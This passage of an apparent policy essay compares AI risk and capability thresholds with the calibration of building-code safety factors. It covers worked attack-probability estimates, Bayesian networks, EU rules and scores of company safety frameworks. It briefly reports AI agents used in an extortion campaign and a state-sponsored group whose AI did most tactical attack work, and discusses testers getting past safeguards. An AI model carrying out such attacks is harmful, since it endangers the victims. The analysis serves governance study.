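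Committees sometimes get a factor wrong. Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, recalculated the Eurocode factor for shear in reinforced concrete (failure along a slanting crack) and found it about 20% too low. A rival formula predicts experimental results more accurately, so it needs a factor of only 1.36 to reach the target, rather than the Eurocode formula's 1.53. Designers who use it can count on about 13% more strength at the same safety level. *Calibrating Partial Factors* reports more generally that the recommended factors give lower reliability than EN 1990 indicates.

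According to Köhler, the choice of target matters a great deal, but exactly how the committee measures deviations from it matters little. If the committee takes an absolute target from cost optimisation, factors calibrated to it may produce buildings with a different reliability, because old design formulas contain an unknown amount of hidden safety. A recent study for the Eurocodes avoided this problem by calibrating to the average reliability of the existing code. Errors in the assumptions then largely cancel out, but the method can't show how safe the buildings are in absolute terms. AI regulators can't use this method yet because they have no proven code to take an average from.

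### Capability thresholds as the simple rule

A capability threshold with required safeguards could serve the same purpose as a partial factor. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving such thresholds from a risk threshold. Once someone has set the acceptable risk, analysts model how a system's capabilities could lead to harm. They use this risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would become too high, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. American nuclear regulators already use general safety goals in a similar way, to decide which new requirements power plants need.

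As an example with invented figures, suppose a regulator wants to keep the yearly probability that a model enables a successful attack on a power grid below 1 in 1,000. Ten groups try each year. Each gets past the model's safeguards with probability s, and a group that gets past them carries out the attack with probability c. The yearly probability is then about 10·s·c, so s·c must be below 1 in 10,000.

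| Level on a hacking test | Highest c at that level | Highest permitted s |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10,000 | 100% (no safeguards needed) |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| High | 1 in 100 | 1% |

A company could follow this table without estimating the risk of an attack, by giving the model the hacking test and having outside testers try to get past the safeguards. But a model at the bottom of a level would get safeguards up to ten times stricter than it needs. Building codes lose accuracy in the same way.

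The first and second columns are much harder to fill in than Sørensen's. He could calculate β for his 54 cases because engineers have measured how much steel and wind vary. The number of attackers and their chances of success are mostly guesses. If a hundred groups try instead of ten, every permitted s falls to a tenth of its value.

Tests of ability also tend to underestimate what a model can do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that these tests typically establish only a lower bound, and that determined attackers may get more out of a model by combining it with other tools. Structural designers allow for weak material by using a pessimistic characteristic value for its strength. An AI rule could similarly allow for underestimated ability by requiring the safeguards for the high level once a model's score comes within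 a fixed margin of that level. A more accurate test would justify a smaller margin, just as the more accurate shear formula justifies a smaller factor.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold only to inform this choice. If an estimate suggests that a capability threshold is too lax, the company could still keep it, provided it has good reasons to distrust the estimate or the capability brings large benefits. A risk estimate could also affect a release directly. If it exceeds the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, who could have a veto, or run more tests with outside evaluators. Under their proposal, risk thresholds could play a larger part as estimates improve.

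This flexibility makes sense while the estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But a limit that only informs a decision gives little protection if the company that wants to release the model also makes the decision.

### Arguments for and against a risk threshold

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, while a capability threshold chosen without one may restrict a harmless ability. If a company measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, it can also hold both to the same limit and spend its safety budget consistently. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would be enough for consistent spending. The limit adds a reason to act on those estimates. A limit also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, so the rule doesn't go out of date when someone invents a better one. But the regulator then needs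 enough expertise to check each company's reasoning.

Critics compare general-purpose models to electricity, which has many uses that its producers can't foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern and would limit the thresholds to certain effects. The thresholds are best suited to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held accountable. A terrorist's use of a chatbot fits that description much better than a bank's use of the same model to score loans.

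Poor estimates are a more serious problem. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might want to attack, so neither can fill in the power-grid table alone.

Companies also have an incentive to underestimate the risk. Setting the limit in advance stops a company from seeing an estimate and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. But the company can still release the model if the estimate falls below the limit, and with so much uncertainty it can usually find defensible assumptions that bring the estimate down far enough.

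Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that companies involve more assessors, including outsiders. They also suggest having each assessor estimate only one step of a scenario. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. No single assessor could then steer the result. But if all five understate their estimates by a factor of two, and the estimates are multiplied together, the final figure is too low by a factor of 32.

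If each scenario has its own limit, a company could also gain a looser overall limit by dividing one danger into several scenarios. Ten scenarios, each with a limit of 1 in 1,000, may together carry a risk of about 1 in 100. A single limit on the combined risk removes this incentive. The American rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total.

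### Models that estimate the risk

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, and these probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it. For example, an arrow might lead from the quality of malicious code that a model can write to whether an attack succeeds. Given new evidence about one node, a program updates the probabilities of all the others.

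The power-grid example works as a very small network. Suppose s is 3%, and experts give the model an 80% chance of being at the medium level and a 20% chance of being at the high level. The average c is then

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028

and the yearly risk is 10 × 0.03 × 0.0028, or 0.84 in 1,000. This is just within the limit.

Now a team of testers uses the model to break into a practice network. Suppose they would succeed 60% of the time with a high-level model and 10% of the time with a medium-level one. Their success raises the probability of the high level to

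(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

The average c rises to 0.0064 and the yearly risk to 1.9 in 1,000, almost twice the limit. The company has to reduce s to about 1.6% to get back below the limit.

The method can combine expert opinion with test data. An expert's estimate counts as a number of imaginary observations, and the more confident the expert is, the larger that number. If an expert expects 10% of attacks to succeed, with a weight of 20 observations, and 9 of 30 real test attacks succeed, the combined estimate is (2 + 9) / (20 + 30), or 22%. Analysts can also vary one input at a time to see which has the largest effect on the risk. In the small example, halving s has the same effect as halving the number of attackers, but the company controls only s.

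Researchers have used Bayesian networks for other rare accidents, such as ship collisions and fires that spread through chemical plants. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier Bayesian networks for cybersecurity, built from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. These networks treated each step of an attack as either a success or a failure, so they left out partial successes. Jackson and colleagues chose cyber risk as a first application partly because companies already collect a lot of data on ordinary attacks, although there is little on attacks that use AI. Some of the data is also biased, because security companies may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it.

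Nobody can yet check such a network against a record of catastrophes, so Jackson and colleagues recommend indirect tests, including whether the network would have predicted recent incidents. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. A network that assumed close human direction would have needed new arrows as well as new numbers within the year.

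Their paper doesn't propose a limit. Even precise estimates, they write, would leave the definition of intolerable risk to society.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but doesn't specify a probability. The company that makes the system is usually the first to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

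That duty doesn't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, has moved the deadline for most standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. The amendment did not change the risk-management duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, concludes that the delay only gives the EU more time. Standards bodies could use that time to work out what "acceptable" means for particular kinds of system.

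For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but again gives no figure. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice and giving the European AI Office a framework that describes how they manage risk. The Code requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Risk estimates are optional, so the Code is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for now. The AI Office can enforce the rules for these models from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

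Sixteen companies had already made a voluntary promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They may define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, so a company can keep the promise without stating a probability.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law may even discourage companies from committing to numbers, because a broken promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% is much easier to measure than a broken promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

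### What the companies have written

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%, if the treatment is exemplary. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed every score. The table lists each company's overall score and an example of how it describes serious risk. Some of the examples come from Jackson and colleagues' survey of cyber thresholds.

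| Company | Score | How the framework describes serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | ability to "significantly enhance or automate" destructive cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | 33% | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| G42 | 24% | automated cyberattacks that could cause critical damage |
| Meta | 21% | automated discovery of software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
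| Google DeepMind | 20% | enough help with cyberattacks to add harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | 18% | "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low or medium skills |
| Amazon | 18% | "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker |
| xAI | 16% | more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage |
| NVIDIA | 16% | a score that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability |
| Magic | 11% | a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws |
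| Naver | 10% | no cyber threshold |
| Cohere | 8% | ratings of likelihood and severity from low to very high |

None of the twelve states a probability of severe harm that the company would accept. The figures from OpenAI and xAI define a consequence class, as California's threshold of 50 deaths does, but they don't set a target probability.

The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach 54%, so closing many of the gaps doesn't require new science. But in risk analysis, the area that includes setting a tolerance, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%.

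Most of these frameworks resemble an uncalibrated building code. They describe levels of ability and matching safeguards, but no company demonstrates in advance that its safeguards would keep the risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind comes closest, scoring 50% on that criterion, because it explains how its security levels follow from particular threats. No company sets a measurable requirement for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak rate, and none documents how it chose its risk tolerance.

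Some AI companies have removed numerical thresholds from their frameworks. OpenAI's first framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations. The company later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues found no explanation. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Structural codes don't let a builder remove a partial factor after a beam fails the check, though xAI may have had good technical reasons for its change.

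The scores have limits. They measure what companies have written, so a careful company can score below a careless one that has a longer document. A threshold also earns credit for being specific even if it is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% where Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%, mainly because it looked at more than the written framework. The scores also cover the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

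### Who may set the number

Köhler describes the choice of a structural target as a game between the code writer and chance. The writer chooses the target before chance determines which building somebody will design, so the writer can't adjust it to suit one client. But an AI company that sets its own threshold often knows which model it will release next, roughly how that model will score, and what a delay would cost.

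Code committees have interests too, since many of their members work for firms that will have to follow the code. But the members have to agree, and the code binds all their firms equally. Jackson and colleagues add that the people who control AI risks are mostly not the people who bear them, and that public opinion can take a long time to force a change in safety standards.

Experts largely agree that companies shouldn't decide alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected responses from 166 of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024. Researchers in Oxford and at the OECD worked on the survey with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

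| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts preferred to have several groups set the thresholds together. The frameworks in use today are closest to the option they liked least.

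Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, the highest neutral share for any statement. Private-sector respondents gave an average rating of −0.08 to the central idea of Koessler and colleagues, that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 from everyone else. The gap was similar for a duty to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, which private-sector respondents rated 0.50 and everyone else rated 1.33.

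The survey is biased towards thresholds, as its authors acknowledge, because it never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool. Schuett is also one of the 2024 proposal's three authors.

The surveyed experts ranked academic institutions first and the general public last, behind AI companies, when rating who should contribute to setting risk thresholds. They also preferred to base thresholds on cost-benefit analysis rather than on people's preferences. An open consultation on the OECD's website drew only 45 participants. Twelve stressed expert assessment, eight stressed public consultation, and one objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

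That is a reason to keep the public out of making the estimate, but not out of setting the target. Code committees separate the two jobs, settling the target first and calculating the factors afterwards. The American nuclear regulator consulted the public when it set its safety goals in the 1980s, and Koessler and colleagues cite this as an example to follow. A panel of citizens could likewise help set the target for AI without having to judge any tests of a model.

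For the concrete beam, the panel could decide whether a failure probability ninety times lower is worth 30% more strength, and leave the factors of 1.33 and 1.83 to the committee. For a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, the panel would need to know how many harmless questions the filter also blocks at each setting, and how much each setting reduces the risk of an attack. A company can already count the blocked questions, but it needs a risk model to estimate the reduction in risk. The panel would have little reason to trust a model that only the company had checked.
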